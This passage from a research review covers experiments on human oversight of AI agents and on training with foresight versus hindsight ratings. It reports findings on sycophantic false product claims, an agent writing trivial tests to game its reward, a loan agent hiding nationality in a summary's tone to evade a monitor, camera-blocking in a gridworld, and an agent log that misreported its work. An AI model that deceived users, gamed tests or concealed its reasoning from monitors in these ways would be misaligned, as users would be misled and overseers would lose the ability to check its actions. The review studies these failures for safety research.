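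People who supervised the actions could intervene before and after each one. They replaced a proposed action with their own 445 times and gave the agent written feedback on a proposal 91 times. After seeing a result, they gave feedback and had the agent try again 163 times. The experiment tested approval combined with a kind of veto, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The four groups got between 47% and 56% of the jobs right, with no reliable difference between them. People who were more involved found the work more demanding and felt less confident.

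### Reviewing a finished answer

People who check a finished job can see what the agent produced, but they may have to read a long record to find out how it did so. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this problem using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web and runs code. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

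In the first study, the participants used the agent themselves. One job was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child, so it estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them found the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

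Sometimes the record was wrong. When one participant ordered a pizza, the agent's log listed three items as added to the shopping cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two.

The second study tested three ways of summarising the record. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a text summary linked its statements to screenshots, and a specification listed the requirements of the job and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each design came with different questions, which may explain part of the difference. Participants' explanations also suggest that the flowchart did badly because people often accepted a wrong answer when the agent's process looked reasonable, even though it had made a mistake within one of the steps.

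Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore built a new display around the specification and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the record. In the third study, 12 new participants each judged four answers with the new display and four with the ordinary record. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web to check it.

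| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| All answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors faster with the new display, but they didn't find more of them. Judging by the published figures, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy rose slightly only because they wrongly rejected two correct answers with the ordinary record and none with the new display. The study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a real improvement in accuracy, and the gain in speed is uncertain too.

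The rise in confidence matters because people who feel sure of a wrong answer have little reason to check further. Green ticks next to the requirements may have contributed to it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as complete, the new display showed a tick, as if the requirement had been checked.

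This is also a reason to be cautious about studies that only ask people how well they understood the agent's work. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a display for research jobs that an agent may work on for hours, and had 14 researchers compare it with an ordinary chat and its files. The researchers reported that with the display they understood the agent's decisions better and found the work less demanding. We cannot tell from their ratings whether they would have found more errors.

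### Silent and visible defects in code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared errors that produce a warning with errors that leave a result that looks correct, in an experiment with 36 people who knew the programming language Python. Each completed six small programming tasks with an agent that wrote code directly into the file. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a visible defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks did not detect. Participants were told that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

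Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. They readily noticed the visible failures, but the experiment gives no comparable rate for these. A comment next to the failed checks explained what was wrong, and participants had to get the checks to pass before they could hand in the task.

The rate for silent defects depended heavily on the defect:

| What the faulty code did | Participants who fixed it |
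|---|---|
| Ignored refunds when adding up a customer's charges | 9 of 12 |
| Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different class tags | 6 of 12 |
| Kept the wrong request when someone joined a waiting list twice | 5 of 11 |
| Kept an old reading from a machine instead of the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Dropped people who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 |
| Merged two classes when one began as the other ended | 1 of 12 |

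In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the compulsory checks, but they often repeated the example in the instructions or asked the agent to review its own code. Someone could find the refund error, for instance, by reading how the code handled refunds or by testing whether a charge followed by an equal refund came to zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that revealed the defect. They misread it in five of these cases, and in another four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

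So a reviewer who can run the finished code still has to predict where an error might be. This weakens the argument that results are easier to check than proposals, since running the code helps only if the reviewer chooses a test that exposes the fault. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Frequent users of AI agents did no better than less frequent users.

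Participants were usually confident even when the defect remained, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of 43 such cases (79%). One ran the tests and the automatic checks and explained that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed, compared with 5.8 on those they missed, so a quick approval may be a better sign of a missed defect than low confidence.

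A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people had a correct task in between, so the difference needs to be tested in a larger experiment.

Learning about their mistakes may have had a longer effect on participants. After the first three tasks, they saw which of their solutions had failed. They had fixed 28% of the silent defects in that round and fixed 51% in the next. Practice could also explain the improvement. If the feedback did help, overseers who never learn the results of their decisions are missing useful training.

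### Which errors each judgement point exposes

The catch rates below come from all six experiments that measured them. The ranges for Hossain and colleagues span the four prompts, and the figures for Yan are for individual approval.

| Experiment | What people judged | How common errors were | Errors caught | Good work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Command | One per session | 14% | Not published |
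| Yan | Action | 7 in 18 | About 60% | Few actions |
| Hossain and colleagues | Action | Half | 45–76% | 8–14% |
| He and colleagues | Plan | Half | 13% | 13% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Finished answer | Half | 54% | 0–8% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Finished code | A third silently wrong | 39% (fixed) | Not measured |

These figures do not show which judgement point works best. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment alone, the rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect, even though the procedure was the same. Researchers could therefore make either form of oversight look better by choosing which errors to test.

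The forms of review differ more clearly in the kinds of error they catch. An overseer reading a plan can see that the agent has left out part of the job, but not that it will later fill in the wrong account number or choose the wrong itinerary. Those details are visible in the exact command, as are obviously destructive actions, if the overseer is still reading. The command does not show harm that depends on where a file came from or what a downloaded program does. A reviewer looking at a finished result can see failures that set off a warning, but will find other faults only by thinking to look for them.

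Some errors are hard to see at any of these points. In the aquarium job, the agent left a box unticked on the website, which assumed that the family did not live in Washington state and affected the price. This happened long after the user could have reviewed the plan. Users would not normally expect a permission prompt for an unticked box, and the final answer gave only an amount of money. Only two participants noticed the assumption, one because the agent mentioned it and the other by happening to watch at the right moment. A list of the agent's assumptions would expose this kind of error if the list were complete.

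None of these experiments assigned some people to approve actions in advance and others to reverse them afterwards. Yan's experiment came closest by assigning people to three different permission schemes, but under all three the action was judged before it happened. The experiment by He and colleagues varied whether people could intervene in the plan or its execution, but didn't separate approval from correction. In both conditions of Zhou and colleagues' experiment, people reviewed work the agent had already done.

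*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) used a default that resembles a veto. Participants watched a recording of OpenAI's agent Operator using websites with manipulative designs. Letting the recording continue counted as approval, and skipping counted as disagreement. But the researchers compared this with people doing the tasks themselves, not with people who had to approve each step. According to Hossain and colleagues, supervising the agent helped people avoid the manipulative designs, but it also narrowed their attention and took more mental effort.

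*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises controlled research on AI oversight for relying on mostly artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. For choosing between approval and veto, the most important limitation is that the experiments involved no real damage. The dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment never ran, and Dissanayake and colleagues' participants could correct the code before anyone used it. These experiments therefore provide estimates of *a* and *b*, the shares of errors that people catch before and after an action, but not of *r*, the share of the harm that they could still undo.

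## Training experiments: rewarding forecasts or outcomes

A user who refuses a permission prompt stops one action, but a rating given during training can affect everything the model does afterwards, because the developer uses it to change the model.

Two experiments seem to conflict on whether that rating should be foresight or hindsight feedback. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, found that a shopping chatbot gave more honest advice when its raters saw outcomes before rating it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, found that a model could learn to cheat when its ratings depended on outcomes.

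### How RLHF turns ratings into a reward

RLHF usually starts with a model that has already learned from examples of good answers. Raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score *R*, and the difference between the two scores determines the prediction:

P(rater prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(*R*₂ − *R*₁))

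If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. If raters prefer answer 1 three times out of four, its score will be about 1.1 higher than answer 2's.

In the last stage, the original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer subtracts a penalty when the model moves too far from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what this process would ideally produce:

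new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(*kR*)

A larger *k* means that the developer pushes harder for high scores and penalises changes less.

Even a moderate preference among raters can have a large effect. Suppose that in 20% of the relevant conversations a chatbot falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, and that raters who cannot check the claim prefer the false answer 75% of the time. With the same rater preference, training raises the share of false answers to 43% when *k* = 1 and to 87% when *k* = 3.

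Training reduces the false answers if raters prefer the honest one. If the model almost never gives the false answer, training also has little to amplify. With *k* = 3, for example, a share of 0.1% would grow only to about 2.6%. But Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often score agreeing with a user's false belief higher than correcting it, and that the gap in scores predicted which way the model's behaviour would shift.

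### Why an immediate rating is a forecast

Someone who rates shopping advice as soon as they receive it has to forecast how the purchase will turn out, and bases that forecast largely on what the chatbot has said. A chatbot can therefore earn a higher score by giving better advice or by making claims that leave the rater too optimistic.

Liang and colleagues describe the difference with two values. Let *U* be the total benefit a user gets from what they do after the conversation, with later benefits counting for less. Then

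- foresight value = E[*U*], given what the rater believes after the conversation;
- hindsight value = E[*U*], given the facts according to a separate world model.

The world model simulates what happens next, and the developer keeps the conversation out of its input. Under both definitions, the chatbot's advice affects the user's decision, as it should. The advice also affects the facts the rater uses to judge that decision, but only under the first definition. For example, a false claim about a television can change which one the customer buys, but it doesn't change the television's actual resolution.

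The rater does not need to see every consequence. If raters choose according to the formula above, hindsight feedback approaches the ideal as they see more steps into the future. After *N* steps, the error in comparing two outcomes is at most

γ^(*N*+1) × (best reward per step − worst reward per step) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the factor by which each further step counts for less. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, the error can be as large as 9 with no hindsight but at most 0.05 after 50 steps. This assumes that the rater sees what would really have happened.

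The same problem arises when no purchase is involved. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for optimising language models for people's well-being, argues that ratings from a single session favour agreement and validation, even when disagreement would serve the user better over time.

### The television that was not known to have 8K resolution

In Liang and colleagues' main task, a customer with one essential requirement asks a chatbot about three products. The chatbot has a table of eight features for each product, and the customer sees at most the prices. An AI model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and simulated the outcomes. It talked to chatbots from two stores and chose the better service, either right after the conversations or after learning how the purchase had turned out. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training.

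They measured the customer's real benefit, or true utility, on a simple scale:

- −1 if the customer bought a product without the required feature;
- 0 if the customer bought nothing;
- the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, if the product had the feature.

In one conversation, the customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Option A cost $1,860 and option C cost $1,438, and both had 8K resolution. Option B cost $1,010, but the chatbot's information did not specify its resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought B. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

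If B turned out to have only 4K resolution, buying it would give a utility of −1, compared with 1 for C and 0.77 (1,438 / 1,860) for A. A rater who did not yet know the outcome would probably still prefer the first chatbot, because an 8K television for $1,010 sounds like the better deal.

Honesty can put a chatbot at an even greater disadvantage when it has nothing suitable to sell. In another conversation, none of the three televisions had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed two of them did, while the one trained with hindsight said none did. The customer's best choice was then to buy nothing, for a utility of 0.

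As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose while true utility fell. With PPO, a method in which the model keeps trying new answers during training, Llama-2-7B reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average utility of −0.71, which is worse for customers than buying nothing. When it was trained on hindsight ratings instead, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but utility was 0.18. With DPO, which trains the model directly on a fixed set of comparisons, utility was −0.51 with immediate ratings and again 0.18 with hindsight ratings. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

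The simulated outcomes did not have to be very accurate. When Llama-2-7B replaced the larger model as the simulator, it made more mistakes, but the chatbot still achieved a utility of 0.12. The chatbot cannot earn a better rating by encouraging the simulator's mistakes, because they do not depend on what it says. However, a simulator with no record of a colleague's unfinished branch would show deleting that branch as harmless every time, and training would reward the deletion.

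Although the model practised only on shopping, training also affected its results on other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up information, Llama-3-8B averaged 44% before this training, 43% after training on immediate ratings and 50% after training with hindsight.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, examined whether RLHF had made the chatbot less knowledgeable or just less honest. The researchers used the models from the first paper and controlled what the chatbot knew about the cheapest product. When its information did not mention the feature, Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases before RLHF and 84.5% afterwards. When its information showed that the product lacked the feature, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The probabilities that the model assigned to these claims in a separate test changed much less. RLHF had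 mostly weakened the link between what the model estimated to be true and what it told the customer.

### What people thought before and after the outcome

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the chatbots, half with each kind. Each participant had one shopping task, asked for information by choosing from a short menu, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service twice, before and after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return it.

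| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Participants were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots before the outcome, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. Satisfaction with the chatbot trained on immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility.

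This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can miss dishonest advice, but the task made dishonesty hard to detect because participants had no product page or other way to check the chatbot's claims. Someone who could look up the television's resolution would not have needed hindsight. Participants in an online study also lose nothing by buying the wrong television, so records of real users who acted on advice are a better guide to the size of the problem.

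The study also did not test people as hindsight raters for training, because an AI model did all the rating. Liang and colleagues compared the model's choices with people's in ten scenarios and found that the model's preferred store matched the majority of 30 people every time. Ten scenarios are too few to rule out differences in harder cases. Hindsight bias could make people give low ratings to sound advice that happened to turn out badly.

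Hindsight training can fail if the rater sees only some of the outcomes. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight described A as the only suitable one, and the customer bought it. The racks were adjustable, so the customer would have had no complaint, despite paying $180 more than necessary.

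Liang and colleagues call this partial hindsight, because the rater learns about the purchased product but not about the alternatives. They also tested oracle hindsight, in which the rater receives all the information. Reviewers rarely have all the information outside a simulation. Someone who checks an agent's finished work sees what the agent did, but not any better option it didn't mention.

### From approval-directed agents to MONA

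The opposite approach rewards forecasts and keeps outcomes out of the rating. It dates back to 2014, when Paul Christiano, who later helped develop RLHF, proposed approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. In chess, it would play the moves its overseer considers strong, even if it could calculate that a different move would win.

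This limits the agent to actions whose value its overseer can recognize. Christiano thought the limit worth accepting because mistakes in the design would do less damage. An agent that pursues a badly specified goal may have reason to hide the problem from people who would correct it. An approval-directed agent with a careless overseer would probably do careless work, which the overseer could notice. The main danger is that the agent finds an action the overseer rates highly only because they do not understand it.

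Researchers who trained models to solve mathematical problems faced a similar choice between rewarding a correct final answer (outcome supervision) and rewarding each step of the working (process supervision). Outcome supervision needs only an answer key, but it also rewards a model that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed process supervision for language models in 2022, and Hunter Lightman and colleagues studied it further in 2023.

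Both kinds of supervision are vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way that its designers would reject if they understood it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that an agent rewarded only for the final result can take bad shortcuts to reach it. But an agent can also satisfy a rule about the process without following its purpose, for example by running a required web search and then guessing the answer. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), one cause of such hacking is that training usually adds up the scores for the steps, which lets a model make up for a bad step with several that look good. Researchers substantially reduced the hacking by judging each step by the lowest score that follows.

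Farquhar and colleagues identify another weakness of process supervision. Even if someone rates every step, ordinary reinforcement learning also gives each step credit for the rewards that come later. An early step can therefore earn a high reward by making later steps easier to cheat on. Ordinary training chooses actions to maximise

*R*₁ + γ*R*₂ + γ²*R*₃ + …

where *R*₁ is the reward for the current step and γ again reduces the weight of later ones. Their alternative, MONA, stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and it maximises

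*R*₁ + *A*₁

*A*₁ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the current action will help with the rest of the task, made without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only through plans that look useful to the overseer. MONA therefore applies approval in advance to training.

Suppose an agent writes ten tests for a program and then writes the program. The tests earn 0.1, and the program earns up to 1, depending on how many tests it passes. With thorough tests, the program passes seven, for a total of 0.8. With trivial tests, it passes all ten, for a total of 1.1. Ordinary training gives the trivial tests credit for the higher total, so the agent learns to write more of them. Under MONA, both sets of tests earn 0.1, so the agent gains nothing by writing tests that are easier to pass.

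Farquhar and colleagues state this as a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could earn more reward by controlling it directly. With ordinary training, an agent has this incentive over the current and all later situations and rewards, whereas with MONA it has one only over the current situation, the current reward and the approval. The proof traces the routes by which an action can affect the agent's training objective. MONA leaves later rewards out of that objective, so no route passes through them.

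The theorem also shows that under MONA the agent still has an incentive to make a bad action look good to the overseer, because approval is part of its objective. A chatbot does this when it falsely claims 8K resolution in a single answer, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot prevent this kind of flattery. MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent needs at least two steps to cheat.

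### Three ways to cheat

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on three tasks they designed to make cheating possible. In each, ordinary training and MONA used the same ratings and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

The first task was the programming problem described above, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash as the agent. A separate copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not coverage. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained agent had learned to write one trivial test ten times. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which was already in order, and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. The ordinarily trained agent earned the higher reward during training, but the MONA agent did better on tests that neither agent had written.

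In the second task, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the decision that would be scored as correct, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. The agent received 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

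The ordinarily trained agent exceeded that limit, and the monitor detected almost nothing. The agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. In one example, a Welsh teacher earned slightly more than she spent, and the agent described her finances favourably. When the researchers changed her nationality to English and nothing else, it described the same figures as a concern. Swapping nationalities sharply reduced the agent's reward, which confirmed that it was using nationality. The swap made no difference to the MONA agent, which scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality.

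The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce hidden reasoning that a monitor misses, but not that the monitor caused it. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score and rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinarily trained agent still hid its reasoning about nationality in the tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

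The third task was a game on a four-by-four grid. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, where a camera detects it and ends the game. It can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes into the hole. Heath (2026) calculated the final rates in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using data that Farquhar and colleagues had released. After ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of games and played as intended in 7.7%. After MONA training, it never blocked the camera and played as intended in 99.9% of games.

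The researchers also varied how many future steps counted towards the reward in this game. Agents became more likely to block the camera as the number rose. But when the overseer's forecasts were less accurate, agents could complete the task only if more steps counted. Developers may therefore have to choose between a capable agent that sometimes cheats and one that doesn't cheat but often fails at its task.

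### When approval depends on the outcome

An overseer might try to improve a forecast by running the rest of the task and seeing what happens. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan applications. They gave the agent's summary to a fixed copy of the model, let the copy decide on the loan, and used the copy's score as the approval for the summary. The training was still short-sighted, because the agent received no credit for its own later decision.

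Even so, the agent learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, because the fixed copy reacted to it. The agent no longer had to cooperate with its later self, but it could still influence the model that produced the outcome.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of constructing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, overseers ask whether the action would help if they had to finish the task themselves. Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be better to ask whether the action looks useful if the agent continues the task, because people can usually evaluate a plan more easily than produce one. Simulating the outcome is less safe, and simulating it with the agent in control gives up most of MONA's benefits. If the overseer runs the whole task in the real world and rewards the result, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

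Forecasts can cause the same problem if they predict the wrong thing. One option in the ranking is to ask a prediction market, in which traders bet on what will happen. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly bet that the agent would earn a high reward. The overseer would then unknowingly approve the cheat in advance.

### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA will almost always earn less of the measured reward, because it gives up strategies that its overseer doesn't understand, including some good ones. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol partly through a move that top players first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues concede that an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned that move. Such an agent can still surpass the expert who teaches it. They prove that it will do at least as well as the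 expert if approval correctly predicts how well the expert would do after each action.

MONA also depends on dividing the task into steps that an overseer can judge. If a step is large enough to contain a whole cheat, MONA offers no protection. In the programming task, the agent could have cheated in a single step by writing a program that looked up the expected answer to each test. Very small steps are easier to judge but require more approvals, and the agent learns less about how they fit together. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that even without an incentive, an agent might come across a multi-step cheat by accident or pursue one because of something it learned elsewhere.

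For these reasons, they did not recommend MONA for 2025 systems. They advised developers to improve their monitoring first, and to consider MONA when they could no longer rely on monitors to catch unacceptable failures.

Most of the camera experiments calculated approval from the intended strategy, which no real overseer could do. Heath replaced this calculation with simple models that had learned to predict whether a move would lead to the intended behaviour or to cheating. The best agent trained this way never blocked the camera, but it played as intended in only 11.9% of games. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once. Longer training might have made them more useful or led them back to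 cheating.

The models in the two main papers date from 2023 (Llama 2) and 2024 (Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash), and no one seems to have repeated either experiment in full on a current model. Newer work suggests that the underlying problem remains. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted older safety games for language model agents. Training reliably increased the reward the agents could see, but it did not improve their score on a hidden measure of safety and sometimes lowered it. This supports the diagnosis in both papers but does not test either remedy.

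### Do the two papers contradict each other?

Farquhar and colleagues see RLHS as a remedy for single-step cheating, but warn that hindsight can encourage cheating over several steps. For future systems that surpass people, they argue that it would be safer to use foresight and deal with single-step cheating by other means, such as methods that help overseers judge difficult work. The two groups therefore disagree about what developers should do, but their results are compatible.

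Applying each method to the other's task suggests why. A chatbot answers a customer in one step, so under MONA the rater would judge the answer as it stands, and the false claim about the television would still be rewarded. In the programming task, hindsight would make the cheat look better if the rater learned that the program had passed all ten of the agent's own tests, but would expose it if the rater saw the results of separate tests.

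This suggests that the agent's influence over the evidence matters more than the timing of the judgement:

| | Agent cannot alter the evidence | Agent can alter the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement before the outcome | Approval based on the intended strategy in the camera game | Rating of a chatbot by a customer who has only its word |
| Judgement after the outcome | Check of whether the television has 8K resolution | Score from a blocked camera or from the agent's own tests |

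Training worked well in both cases on the left and badly in both on the right. The dishwasher example also fits this explanation. The chatbot could not change the facts about any dishwasher, but partial hindsight gave it some influence over the evidence, because recommending option A determined which facts the customer would see.

The loan experiment does not fit as neatly. The agent did influence the fixed copy's decisions, but the score accurately reflected those decisions. However, it rewarded decisions that matched nationality, which the designers did not want, and no protection against tampering would have fixed that. In the shopping task, by contrast, the score measured what the customer wanted. Hindsight therefore requires evidence that the agent cannot distort and a score that leaves out nothing important. MONA has an advantage if a developer doubts the score, because an overseer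 who reads the steps may object to something the score leaves out.

These comparisons involve different tasks, models and training methods, so they support the explanation without proving it. Neither group ran the stronger test of using one task and separately varying when the rater judges and whether the agent can affect what the rater sees.

A developer could still use both ideas to train the agent that tidies branches. After each practice run, a rater could check which colleagues had lost work, using a copy of the server that the agent cannot edit. This would expose harmful deletions that had looked harmless in the command. The developer could use approval without outcomes for steps that might affect the record, such as changing the server's logs or writing the summary that the rater reads. Those steps would be hard to identify in advance, and the loan agent's use of tone suggests that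 some would look innocent.

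## Debate experiments: judging with arguments instead of outcomes

An overseer who has to judge an action before seeing its outcome could get help from a second AI model that argues against the action. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training models to debate each other. Two models state their answers to a question, then take turns making short statements to a judge, who may know much less than they do. Only one model can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's false claims. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, training models to win debates should make them honest. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can settle whether this holds in a given setting.

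The main example in "AI safety via debate" is a choice of holiday. One model, Alice, recommends Alaska, and the other, Bob, recommends Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one model has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind.

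With the debate, the judge only has to decide whether the passport objection is a good one, rather than think of it without help, as premortems try to encourage people to do. The judge also hears very few of the possible arguments about beaches, weather and cost, but if both models argue well, those few should be the ones that decide the question. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a professional's move was good but can count the score after two professionals have played the game out.

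In theory, this lets a judge settle questions that are far too large to check directly. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a trillion, and must also state how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. After about 40 such halvings, they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

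Debate is mainly a training method. Once the models have learned from the judge's verdicts, they can answer without a debate. For an agent that acts in the world, Irving and colleagues propose one debate for each action during training. The verdict would be a reward based on the judge's forecast, like the approval in MONA.

### Claims the judge can look up

In the holiday debate, Bob can show the judge an official page that promises a passport within two weeks, but not that this particular passport will arrive on time. If Alice replies that the passport office is running late this year, the judge has to weigh two forecasts.

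A debate about finished work can narrow to a fact the judge can look up. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical debate between two models over a pull request (a set of proposed changes to shared code). One model claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The other defends the function by tracing it step by step. They narrow their disagreement to a single step that uses a library (ready-made code from elsewhere), and then to which version of the library the live system runs. The judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

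Irving and colleagues illustrate a limit of debate with a tossed coin. Arguing over which side landed up is pointless unless someone eventually uncovers the coin. In their first experiment, two programs saw a handwritten digit and argued for different readings of it. Each revealed three pixels, which it could not fake, to a simple image-recognition model that acted as judge. The judge picked the right digit 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when it saw six random pixels. Accuracy fell to 74.4% when the dishonest program no longer had to commit to one wrong digit at the start.

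A debate about a plan can also include claims that the judge can check. If an agent proposes to delete old branches, its opponent could quote the server's records to show that a colleague added work to one of them two days ago. The judge would still have to predict whether the colleague will miss that work. Debate should therefore help an approver most when evidence of the danger already exists but the approver has not found it, and less when the danger depends on what other people or systems will do next.

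### Experiments with human judges

The debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) were people, most of them from New York University's debate team. They argued over questions about science fiction stories that the judge had not read, with one debater defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. Both could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. In the comparison condition, consultancy, the judge questioned a single adviser, who argued for a wrong answer half the time.

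Judges in the debates saw only 3.5% of the story on average. In consultancy, where a single adviser argued without an opponent, advisers defending the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, often because the judge could not get them to reveal the key passage. In a debate, the opponent could quote that passage. Even so, in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. When GPT-4 argued in place of humans, debate did no better than consultancy, with judges choosing the right answer 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 chose less useful quotes than humans did and was worse at defending wrong answers.

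Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had more success with AI debaters on the same kind of question. For each statement, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 drafts and the software picked the most persuasive. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues warn that the debate result depends on verified quotes. Without them, the dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer was right, and the judge could not find out. A debater could mislead a judge in the same way when forecasting what a plan will do.

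Judges of these stories had no opinion beforehand, whereas an overseer may start with a wrong one. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this situation in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, in which 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics judged factual claims about the disease. They excluded claims whose truth was likely to change over time. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. Sceptics also did slightly better with debate, but that difference could be due to chance.

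In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about technologies that few of them knew well. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only funded early research. About half the judges began with a false belief about the technology. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters.

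In all four experiments, the judges answered factual questions with known answers rather than making forecasts. The table shows how often they were right.

| Experiment | Subject | Judge | Before or without help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Unread story | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Unread story | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
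| Khan and colleagues | Unread story | AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 | People | 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Technologies | People | 41% | 49% | 58% |

In every experiment, human judges did 9 or 10 percentage points better with a debate than with one adviser. But the adviser was wrong half the time by design, which made it easier for debate to do better. The gain over the judges' own answers varied much more, from 7 points for COVID-19 to over 30 for the stories in Michael and colleagues' experiment, where the debaters could quote a text that the judge could not see. The judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment improved by 16 points, but only to 58% on questions with two possible answers. A weighted vote among several judges did better, rising from 46% to 65%.

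### When the judge can see the evidence

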